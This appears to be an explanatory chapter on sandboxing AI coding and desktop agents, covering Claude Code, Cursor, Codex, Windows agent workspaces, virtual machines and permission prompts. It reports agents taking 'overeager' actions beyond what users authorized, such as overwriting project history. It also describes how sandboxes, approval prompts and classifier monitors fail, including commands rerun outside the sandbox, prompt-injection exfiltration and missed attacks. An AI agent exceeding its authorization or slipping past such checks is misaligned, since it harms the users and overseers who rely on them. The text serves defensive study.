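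When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may run it again outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, Alice approves the rerun, a second AI model reviews it, or it happens without any check. In Cursor's recommended mode, a model reviews such reruns, and Cursor acknowledges that the model can make mistakes. Alice can turn off Claude Code's reruns, but then she has to do some tasks herself.

Another weak point is that Claude Code, by default, runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing. An administrator can make it exit instead. According to an older Cursor page, *Terminal*, Cursor's agent requests approval for each command if the Linux kernel lacks the features the sandbox needs.

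### Why agents may read almost everything

All three products limit writing much more tightly than reading. Development tools look for libraries, certificates and settings in many folders, and a missing file can break a build in ways that are hard to diagnose. When Codex switched to separate accounts, even simple commands would have failed in many situations without the additional read permissions.

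As a result, the agent in Alice's sandbox can read her documents, private keys, and cloud credentials. Anthropic warns that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide. Cursor's default always allows reads of the folder that usually holds SSH keys. A sandbox with these settings protects the integrity of Alice's files, but their secrecy depends almost entirely on the network limits.

In the phishing exercise at Anthropic, a sandbox with Claude Code's default rules would have let the command read the credentials file, but uploading it to an unfamiliar address would have required approval. The approval step might have stopped the theft, though the employee had already agreed to run the prompt and might have approved the connection too.

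Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access, even if the user cares about only one of them. A hijacked agent with network access could send out the user's keys, and without file limits it could get that access by changing files outside the sandbox.

Network limits on commands also don't stop data from reaching the company that runs the model. The harness sends the model the contents of the files that Claude reads, with or without a sandbox. If a command prints a private key, the key is likely to become part of the conversation sent to the model.

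Users can choose stricter limits on what commands can read. In October 2026, Cursor added a mode that lets sandboxed commands read only the project, a list of approved folders and the system files that common tools need. They can read only the list of known servers in the SSH folder. Claude Code has a similar setting, and Codex users can define their own profiles of file and network permissions. None of these is the default, presumably because each makes ordinary commands more likely to fail.

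Claude Code can also let a command use a credential without seeing it. The command receives a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to sites that Alice has approved for that credential. A script that tries to print or store the credential gets only the placeholder. The proxy must decrypt the command's web traffic to make the replacement, and this feature is still experimental. For credentials stored in files, placeholders work on Linux, but on the Mac Claude Code blocks access to the file instead.

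### What the published figures measure

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. Both companies noticed that people who see many prompts stop reading them carefully, so fewer interruptions could improve security as well as convenience.

However, neither figure measures how much harm was prevented, since a sandbox that allowed everything could also eliminate prompts. To show a security benefit, the companies would have to count the damaging actions that the sandbox blocked, or compare losses with and without it. They would also have to count harmful changes inside the project that now happen automatically, but that a user might have noticed in a prompt.

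The two percentages aren't comparable either. Anthropic counted prompts among its own staff, who may work differently from its customers, while Cursor counted how often agents stopped. Cursor doesn't say whether the sandboxed and unsandboxed agents had similar tasks, and users who turned the sandbox on may have differed from those who didn't. Neither company gives the number of users or sessions behind its figure. It's believable that sandboxing reduces interruptions, since both products let many sandboxed commands run without approval, but the size of the reduction may be quite different elsewhere.

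### Agents that don't know the rules

A sandbox can also make an agent less effective. Betts and colleagues compared agents with and without the sandbox on Cursor's internal benchmark and noticed that sandboxed agents often repeated a blocked command without requesting more access. Ordinary error messages do little to help an agent recognize that the sandbox caused the failure. Inside bubblewrap, a hidden file looks like a missing one, and according to Anthropic's troubleshooting guide, a blocked connection can look like a network failure.

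Cursor had already described the sandbox in its agents' instructions. It then changed the harness so that the result of a failed command includes the rule that caused the failure and sometimes a recommendation to request more rights. According to Betts and colleagues, agents recovered "far more gracefully" and did significantly better on benchmarks, though the company published no scores. Claude Code similarly names the site that the proxy refused.

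An agent that knows which rule blocked it can look for a permitted way to do the task or request an exception. Some of those requests will be unnecessary, and a tired user may approve them anyway. Keeping the rules secret would still be a poor defence, because the operating system enforces them whatever the agent knows. The greater risk is that the agent will recommend an exception when a safer method would have worked.

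### Fixed rules and decisions at run time

In most of these designs, the harness sets a command's limits before the command starts. But the right limits may change partway through. A script that first installs libraries and then runs tests needs the network only for the first step. If the script keeps network access during the tests, a malicious library can send out any data it finds.

Sandlock, the Linux sandbox by Wang and Zheng, separates the rules that are known in advance from those that depend on what the command does. Inside the kernel, Landlock and seccomp enforce the fixed rules, such as which folders a command may change and which system calls it may never make. A supervisor process outside the sandbox decides the rest, such as whether a command may connect to a particular computer, or whether a web request may fetch data but not send any.

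When a command tries to connect to another computer, the kernel pauses it and notifies Sandlock's supervisor. The supervisor copies the address from the command's memory, checks the copy against the list of permitted destinations, and uses that copy to make the connection itself. The command can't substitute another address after the check, because nothing reads the original again. If Sandlock can't decide safely, it refuses the action.

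The program that uses Sandlock can also supply its own code to tighten the rules during a run. For example, that code could withdraw network access for the rest of the run when the script starts the test program. Wang and Zheng warn against treating a program's name as a boundary, since hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or write its own version. The name is useful only as a signal to change the rules that the kernel or supervisor enforces.

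Claude Code's automatic mode has a related feature. Claude lists the sites a command needs, and a second model reviews the list together with the command to decide whether the access is reasonable. An approved list applies only to that command and only while it runs. Sandlock's supervisor makes its decisions by programmed rules instead, but in both cases ordinary software enforces the decision.

Sandlock can also record a command's file changes separately, so that Alice can inspect them before she applies or discards them. This would help with a mistaken deletion inside the project, which the other sandboxes allow. It can't take back data the command has already sent over the network.

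Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead on one laptop-class computer with six processor cores and 8 GB of memory. They compared Sandlock with Docker and with no sandbox, using the database program Redis as a heavy workload.

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Redis, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
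| Redis, reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Sending a short message and getting a reply, through the supervisor | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The differences between Sandlock and no sandbox in the Redis tests are within the normal variation between runs. The delay in the last row is too short to matter for an agent, whose requests to a model take at least a tenth of a second.

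Docker's slow start matters more, because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new container for each one would add about eight seconds of waiting per minute, compared with less than a fifth of a second for Sandlock. But an agent can keep one container open for a whole session, which would avoid most of Docker's delay.

There is less evidence that Sandlock is secure. Its developers ran ten checks, including attempts to read a file outside the permitted folders, connect to an unlisted computer and use too much memory. All ten had the intended result. The checks show that the rules work in cases the developers had thought of, but nobody tried to break out of the sandbox. Some limits are also weaker than they look. The supervisor counts the memory a program requests, but Wang and Zheng recommend stronger kernel controls against a program that deliberately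 tries to exhaust the machine's memory. Rules about individual web requests work on encrypted traffic only if the confined program trusts a certificate from the sandbox.

Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different rights, each passing its output to the next. One stage might read Alice's customer list without network access, while a second contacts a website but can't open the list. If a prompt injection takes over the second stage, that stage still can't open the list. But it receives whatever the first stage passes on, so the division helps only if Alice or her agent's developer keeps the customers' details out of that output.

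## Separate accounts, sessions and virtual machines for agents

A sandboxed command usually runs under Alice's account, in the same desktop session as her open windows and on her computer's kernel. Developers who want stronger separation can give the agent its own account, session or kernel, or a combination of these.

An agent with a separate user account has its own profile folder, and the operating system blocks it from Alice's private files just as it blocks Ben. Alice can still share a folder by adding the agent's account to the folder's access control list. A separate account also makes an audit trail possible. If a file disappears, the system's logs can show whether Alice's account or the agent's deleted it, which isn't possible if both use her account. The Codex sandbox runs commands under separate accounts in this way.

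A session contains the programs, windows and input that belong to one sign-in. When Ben signs in without signing Alice out, Windows keeps her session running in the background with its own screen, clipboard and keyboard input. An agent in its own session can click and type without affecting Alice's session.

A virtual machine (the guest) runs its own kernel, which handles requests from the programs inside it. The hypervisor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. A program that exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel may become root in the guest, but to get into the host it needs another flaw, either in the hypervisor or in a channel through which guest and host exchange files and messages. Separate accounts and sessions share the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw could defeat both.

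### Agents that click and type

Some agents operate ordinary desktop programs through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, much as assistants do through Android's Computer Control. This lets them use programs that can't be controlled with commands, but a process sandbox does little to limit such an agent.

Suppose Alice's agent runs in a sandbox that hides her browser profile but lets the agent use her screen. The agent can still open her email by clicking on the browser's window, because the browser runs outside the sandbox and treats the click as hers. Android's accessibility services create the same problem. The agent may also see a message from her doctor in another window, or read a password she has copied to the clipboard. Because she and the agent share one keyboard, her typing can end up in a window the agent has just opened.

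How much a program can see and do in other programs' windows depends on the desktop system.

| System | Who can see other programs' windows | Who can click and type in them |
|---|---|---|
| X11 on Linux | Normally any program connected to the display | Normally any program connected to the display |
| Wayland on Linux | The desktop's own software; others after the user agrees | The desktop's own software; others after the user agrees |
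| Windows | Any ordinary program in the session, unless a window opts out of capture | Any ordinary program, except in windows with a higher integrity level |
| macOS | Apps with the Screen Recording permission | Apps with the Accessibility permission |

X11, the older display system on Linux, was built on trust between programs, so any program can capture the whole screen, record keystrokes meant for another window and send fake ones. A sandbox for X11 programs therefore has to block the connection to the user's display or provide a second display.

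Wayland, the successor to X11, gives each program access only to its own windows and the input meant for them. An agent that needs more has to request it through a portal, which lets the user share a single window or the whole screen. Permission to send input normally covers the whole desktop. Some desktops weaken Wayland's protection by letting any program capture the screen. Older X11 programs run together in a compatibility layer, where they can still read one another's windows and input.

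On Windows, integrity levels stop an ordinary agent from clicking in a program that runs as administrator, but they don't separate ordinary programs from each other. An agent that can't open the password manager's database could still take a screenshot of the password manager while the user has it open.

On macOS, the consent system, TCC, controls the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. Alice has to grant them in System Settings, but each one gives access to all applications. If she grants both to an agent to fill in a spreadsheet, the agent can also see and operate her bank's website. If the agent runs in a terminal, macOS generally attaches the permissions to the terminal, as it does with Full Disk Access.

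Android's Computer Control uses a virtual display to limit an agent's clicks to a few chosen programs. None of these desktop systems normally lets Alice do this, but a separate session comes close, because the agent can operate only the programs running in it.

### Agent accounts and the agent workspace

Microsoft announced a separate Windows session for agents in October 2025, together with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in desktop programs. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent gets its own standard account, without administrator rights. The programs it operates also run under that account, so Windows can distinguish their actions from the user's.

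The agent works in an agent workspace, a contained environment with its own desktop and a limited view of Alice's. She can watch the agent's progress and take over. In the first preview, the workspace was a separate Windows session, which Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes as more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine such as Windows Sandbox.

The agent can request access to six folders in Alice's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, turning on the feature granted read and write access to all six whenever an agent needed them. A preview build in December 2025 added a consent prompt and a setting for each agent, with the choices "always", "ask every time" and "never". The setting covers the six folders together, so an agent that Alice allows to open Pictures can also open her tax return in Documents. The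 agent can also open any folder that all signed-in users can open, such as the public profile.

By default, the agent cannot access the rest of Alice's profile, including the usual locations of her private keys, cloud credentials and browser profile. The default sandboxes of Codex, Cursor and Claude Code let an agent read those locations. A browser that the agent opens has none of Alice's saved logins. This protects her accounts, but an errand on a website where she is a customer needs a new login.

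Because the agent runs in a separate account, it can use programs installed for all users, but not those that Alice installed only for herself. Microsoft suggests installing programs for a single user to limit which ones agents can use, and notes that an administrator can also install a program specifically for agents.

Agents can also use connectors, which are MCP servers that give them access to apps and system tools. Windows runs many of these in a separate session too, under an agent account, but servers packaged as MCP bundles can't run there yet. A tool outside the session may have rights that the agent lacks, so the separation depends partly on how the developer packaged the tool.

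The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. This enables it for everyone who uses the computer, although newer builds still ask before an agent opens a user's folders. Microsoft advises people to enable it only if they understand the risks, which include prompt injection, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature*.

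Programs designed for one person per session sometimes behave oddly. While an agent was active in the preview, the computer would not go to sleep, and Windows could warn anyone shutting it down that someone else was still using it.

Microsoft has made a stronger commitment to the workspace than to Administrator protection. It wrote in October 2025 that the workspace relies on recognized security boundaries, which the company would defend under its servicing criteria. The commitment is credible because Windows has long separated accounts and sessions, but it does not cover misuse of files that Alice has shared with the agent.

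### Microsoft Execution Containers

The agent workspace was designed mainly for agents that use a desktop. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), previewed in June 2026, have a wider purpose. By default, MXC uses a process container on Windows, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS to enforce the limits that a developer declares.

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October announcement of the general release, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may read and change the website's code but only read the production server's configuration. Without that limit, it might change the server because that seemed the fastest way to finish. The agent doesn't control the policy that sets these permissions, so it can't grant itself more access.

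The process container leaves the agent in the user's environment and restricts which files and connections it can use. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents, which have to respond quickly, and GitHub adopted it early for its Copilot command-line agent. For long-running work, or for an agent that needs its own desktop, Microsoft recommends a separate session with its own account. The separate session protects the user from fake windows, injected keystrokes and leaks through the clipboard. But Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions at first, which presumably suit background work better than tasks that require clicking and typing.

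The June preview was not ready to contain hostile code. Microsoft warned that some generated policies were too permissive, which it promised to fix before a wider release, and that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. On Windows, the preview also didn't support denied paths, so a policy couldn't open a project folder while protecting the `.git` folder inside it, which the Codex sandbox does.

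Several related features had not shipped by the general release in October, or were still in testing when Microsoft last described them.

| Feature | Latest status in Microsoft's announcements and press reports |
|---|---|
| Agent accounts and workspace | In preview as of December 2025 |
| Microsoft Execution Containers | Generally available since October 2026 |
| Separate sessions through MXC | Experimental in June 2026, on a preview version of Windows |
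| Virtual machines through MXC | Experimental code in June 2026; still a future option in October |
| Linux containers through MXC on Windows | Experimental code in June 2026; planned |
| Cloud PCs for agents | Available since June 2026 at the latest; MXC support planned |
| Separate agent identities and company-wide policies for MXC | Announced as "soon" in October 2026 |

General availability lets developers who can't build their own sandbox use MXC, but it doesn't make MXC a formal security boundary, as the history of Administrator protection shows. Millward lists Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the agents that support MXC, and reports that Anthropic is expected to add support to Claude Code, which could fill the gap in its sandbox on Windows.

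Companies that mainly want an audit trail may not need a second account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement in which the agent stays in the user's session and Windows can tag its processes and access tokens, so the records show which actions came from the agent. Containers limit the agent's tool calls. The agent's own process still shares the user's screen and clipboard unless other controls restrict it.

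### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, uses a virtual machine on the user's own computer. Claude Code relies on programmers to judge whether a shell command needs an exception to the sandbox. Anthropic did not expect Cowork's users to be able to do this, so it wanted a boundary that was always on.

The first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, which had its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. The only host folders visible inside the virtual machine were the workspace folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine received a token with narrower rights for each session.

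Cowork's original design had no equivalent of the process that lets Claude Code run some commands outside its sandbox. Claude could damage files in the workspace, but nothing on the host could grant it an exception.

With this design, Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop, the part of the harness that communicates with the model, to the host. The code that Claude runs stays in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine crashes, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault.

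Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on this code. That is true of code execution, but a flaw in the loop now exposes the host more directly than before. Anthropic's experience suggests that this matters, since it found standard hypervisors and system call filters dependable, while its own network proxy let data out through a permitted site.

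Anthropic also moved local MCP servers from the virtual machine to the host. They had been hard to audit in the virtual machine, updates to it could break them, and some had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. On the host they work like any other software the user installs, but the virtual machine no longer confines them. If Alice installs a server that can change her customer database, an agent in the virtual machine can use the server to make those changes, with whatever rights she gave the server. Company administrators can decide which servers employees may use.

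Cowork has three modes for shared folders: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The third mode would stop an agent from deleting the photographs in a folder but still let it add captions in new files. It protects less against bad edits, because an agent that can write to a file may be able to replace its contents. In every mode, the software has to follow symbolic links before it checks whether a path is permitted.

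The virtual machine also hid Claude's activity from endpoint detection software, which many companies install to monitor the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. The software could detect only that a virtual machine was running. Administrators can now retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

| Design choice | Gained | Given up |
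|---|---|---|
| The whole agent in a virtual machine | No process on the host can exempt a command | Cowork fails if the machine fails; security software can't see inside |
| Agent loop on the host | Claude can respond and help when the machine fails | The virtual machine no longer contains faults in the loop |
| Local tool servers on the host | Easier audits and access to local programs | The virtual machine no longer limits the servers |
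| Different modes for shared folders | Less damage from mistakes | Some tasks need wider access |
| Event logs for administrators | A record of what happened | No live view |

### Why few people use a sandbox

Anthropic could build a virtual machine into Cowork, but most programmers who want one for a coding agent have to install it themselves. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed people about the difficulties and then developed a microVM for Macs to address them.

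The informal online survey had 80 respondents, 68 of whom used coding agents. Among the agent users, 26 (38.2 percent) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. The most common sandboxes in current use were Docker Sandboxes, with 12 users, and full virtual machines, with 9.

Of the 33 current and former users, 8 had trouble with network connections and ports, 8 complained about having to set up their tools, settings and logins again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only 4 complained about speed. Nine of the current users reported no significant difficulties, but 6 of the 7 former users felt the security benefit had not been worth the effort.

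The 35 people who had never used a sandbox gave different reasons. Of these, 21 had never considered it and 11 didn't know of any good options, while only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Better usability might keep existing users, but it would do little for people who have never thought about the problem, while a sandbox that is on by default would reach them.

Prasakis recruited respondents from a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects the real share of sandbox users to be lower than 38.2 percent. But the question may have missed some sandbox users, because seven of those who had "never used" a sandbox said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. If all seven were using it, the share would rise to 33 of 68, or about 49 percent.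 Some of the 26 Codex users may also have had its sandbox on without thinking of it as one.

### What SideKernel shares with the host

SideKernel starts a small Linux virtual machine on a Mac and makes the current folder available inside it. The virtual machine comes with Claude Code installed, and SideKernel copies in the user's Claude skills and plugins from the Mac. The `save` command keeps newly installed programs for the next start.

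Claude's login credentials normally stay outside the virtual machine, and a proxy on the host adds them to the requests that Claude sends to Anthropic. Claude can run a command to request a file from outside the project, and the user approves or refuses the request in a macOS dialog. This broker works much like a file picker, except that Claude proposes the file instead of the user.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM products using 23 tests based on the three main groups of complaints. A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task.

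| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis developed one of the products, chose the tests and did the scoring. To reduce bias, Prasakis set the criteria in advance and scored only whether a feature existed. Even so, the results depend heavily on the choice of tests. Only SideKernel passed the two tests for copying text and images to or from a Claude session, and only Docker Sandboxes passed the tests for a log of contacted sites and for storing the user's own secrets.

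The scoring was also not entirely consistent. One test required that the user be able to bring an outside file into a running sandbox without typing a command on the host. Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM passed, although the paper's notes describe such a command for each. If the test were applied strictly, Docker Sandboxes would have 18 points. The large gap between the top two products and the others is more informative than the tie. However, it reflects features for interactive coding, and two of the lower-scoring products are mainly for agents that developers control from their own software.

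None of the 23 tests involved an attempt to escape, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. The user can block all outside connections except the one to Anthropic's service, but can't make exceptions for a list of other sites. All four competitors allow this.

Some conveniences in SideKernel reopen channels that the virtual machine had closed. When a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the host, which Prasakis acknowledges could expose a malicious service there. The shared clipboard is another such channel, though Prasakis lists no risk for it. If Alice copied text from the agent's window and pasted it into an ordinary terminal, any command in the text could run with all her rights.

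### Costs and strength compared

The stronger separations take longer to start and make it harder to use existing programs and files.

| | Process sandbox | Separate account and session | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Milliseconds per command | Administrator approval once, then a new session | A second kernel has to boot |
| Programs available | Those the user already has | Those installed for all users or for the agent | Those installed in the guest |
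| File sharing | The user's own files, within the sandbox's rules | Folders shared through access control lists | Shared folders or copies |
| Screen and clipboard | Often the user's own | Separate | Separate, unless the product connects them |
| Kernel | The host's | The host's | The guest's |

Cowork and SideKernel can keep one virtual machine running for a whole session, so the user waits for it to boot only once. A session without a second kernel uses fewer resources. Microsoft says the workspace's use of memory and processor time depends on how active the agent is.

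Compatibility problems can rule out a virtual machine. An agent in a Linux guest on a Mac can't test a native Mac app, for example, though an agent in a Seatbelt sandbox can. Shared folders also behave differently from local ones. In Prasakis's tests, Microsandbox and SmolVM did not preserve file permissions between host and guest. None of the five products notified a program in the guest when someone edited a shared file on the host, so a tool that rebuilds a project after every change might not detect Alice's edits.

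A virtual machine has the strongest boundary of the three against a hostile program, because the program can't send requests directly to the host's kernel. Account separation, sessions and hypervisors have all had security flaws, so the user still has to install updates. Microsoft suggests microVMs for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted external code. If Alice wants an agent to examine a stranger's project, a virtual machine containing only that project is worth the extra time. For a small change to her own code, a process sandbox is faster and lets the agent use the tools she already has.

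## Permission prompts and permission by selection

Whichever boundary Alice chooses, her agent will sometimes need access to something outside it, such as another folder or a new website. She can grant access by answering a permission prompt, such as "Allow this command?", or by selecting the item itself. For example, when she picks a photo in an Open dialog, the editor receives that photo and no other file. A prompt interrupts her work, while selection grants access through something she was doing anyway. Coding agents rely mostly on prompts.

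### Do people see the request?

A permission prompt protects a user only if she sees the request, understands it, and refuses it when it is wrong. Microsoft's planned consent prompts for Windows depend on the same three conditions.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested permission prompts on phones. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements in apps, and watched another 25 use their own phones to find and install an app for shopping coupons while talking through what they were looking at. The researchers did not mention permissions first or reveal that they studied security.

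In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The proportion was nearly the same in the observed sessions, where 4 of 24 people looked (the researchers left out one who had never installed an app without help). Ten others knew the page listed permissions but didn't look, and the remaining ten had never noticed the list. Three people said they used to read it but had stopped. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another design would have worked better.

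A coding agent's prompt is harder to miss because the agent waits for an answer, but users can configure the agent not to show it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered anything run through Python or a similar interpreter, which is nearly the same as approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks.

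### Do they understand it?

Felt and colleagues also gave each survey respondent three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only 8 of 302 people got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, but about half the answers were at least partly right. Some of the errors came from the wording. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let an app charge their credit card, compared with 30 who knew that it let the app make calls.

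Better wording can help users understand permission prompts. In a Microsoft laboratory study that Fathi describes, only 13 percent of participants could say in detail why a User Account Control prompt had appeared in Windows Vista, and some didn't remember seeing one. With redesigned prompts, 83 percent could explain in detail why the prompt had appeared. But explaining why a prompt appeared is easier than judging whether to approve it. Fathi also doesn't give the number of participants.

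An agent's requests are harder to judge than either of these, because the text of a command often doesn't determine what the command does. If a prompt shows `make clean`, Alice can't tell whether the project's build file deletes temporary files or her photographs. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test of this problem with AI models as the approvers. Each dangerous task had a safe version with the same request and command, but the command ran a harmless tool. Approvers that relied on the text blocked both versions alike. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm but not the number of needless refusals, while seeing the actual effects reduced both. A person who sees only the command also can't see its effects.

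Developers are aware of some of these gaps. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants understood an agent mainly through what they could see and review, such as changed files and logs, and were much less sure how it used data or what else it did in the background.

### Do they refuse when they should?

The approval rates companies have published are high. Fathi reported that home users with administrator accounts approved 89 percent of prompts in the original Vista and 91 percent in its first service pack, and worried that users were responding out of habit. Anthropic first reported that users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts, then reported 97 percent in August 2026.

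These rates don't show that people approve carelessly, because most requests may deserve approval. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of all prompts, and someone who approved without reading would approve 100 percent. A rate of 97 percent could come from a user who refused all 10 harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This is consistent with people reading plans more carefully. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

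Surveys give more direct evidence of careless approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command that uploads a file leaves no trace in the code, so careful code review can't catch it. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. They may use agents more, and so have seen more problems and grown more tired of prompts, but the survey can't establish the cause.

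An experiment could settle the matter by mixing requests known to be harmful with ordinary ones and counting how many people refuse the harmful ones. It should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a user who refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

Anthropic has done a good part of this. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which an AI model reviews actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Combining the published figures gives this breakdown:

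| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People refused the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when they saw it early in a session, and about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is the best available evidence of prompt fatigue, although people with long sessions may have differed from the others in other ways.

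Anthropic ran the study itself and used it to justify a change to its product. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would do them no harm, so they may have been less careful than Alice would be with her own files. On the other hand, they knew somebody was evaluating them, and the command was obviously harmful. Even if people refused such commands three times as often on their own computers, they would still approve more than half. Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless requests.

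### Approving more and interrupting more

Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, according to Anthropic, but they also interrupt Claude more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent.

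Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase may occur because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer refuse an action at a prompt and can object only by interrupting.

Watching an agent works well for mistakes that develop slowly, such as rewriting the wrong part of a program, but an upload or a deletion may be over before Alice has read the command. Anthropic also expects watching to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

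Sandboxing also reduces the number of prompts, by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use, but users still have to answer the rest. Some harnesses offer a "don't ask again" button for these. Salerno and colleagues caution against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may be approving out of fatigue.

### Letting a model approve

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the classifier that reviews the agent's actions receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. This makes it harder for the agent to lead the classifier to a bad decision, and keeps most planted instructions away from the classifier. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue.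 After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to decide again.

Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier catches about 83 percent of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. That figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 91 percent. The classifier also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and it blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from ordinary work at Anthropic.

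In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history on the server, a mistake that a tired person at a permission prompt might also make.

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it wrote that the feature was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured what typical people do, not what careful reviewers can do. Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team plans in August. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

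Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from the company Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The test shows little about what auto mode adds, since only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any permission checks. Automatic review made a clearer difference in OpenAI's Codex, where it reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model since superseded, from 19 percent to just under 6 percent.

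Alice could instead write her own rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules participants wrote about acceptable consequences blocked less overreach than asking them to approve each action or leaving the review to a model. Writing a good rule requires people to foresee what an agent might do, which seems at least as hard as judging an action when it comes up.

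### A question that came too late

A permission prompt also has to appear before the action it covers. When a user opens a project in Claude Code for the first time, Claude Code shows a prompt asking whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities to Anthropic, including three in which code ran before the user agreed. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings while starting up, and those settings could make it run a command before the user had a chance to answer "no".

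The wording of the question was fine, and a more attentive user would have been no safer, because Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had accepted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three faults by making Claude Code read and apply the settings only after the user accepts. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

### Selecting instead of answering

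Permission by selection avoids many of the problems with permission prompts. When Alice picks a photo in an Open dialog, her choice gives the program access to that photo, so she has no separate request to notice, interpret or refuse. Apple's Powerbox and the Linux portals grant access to files this way.

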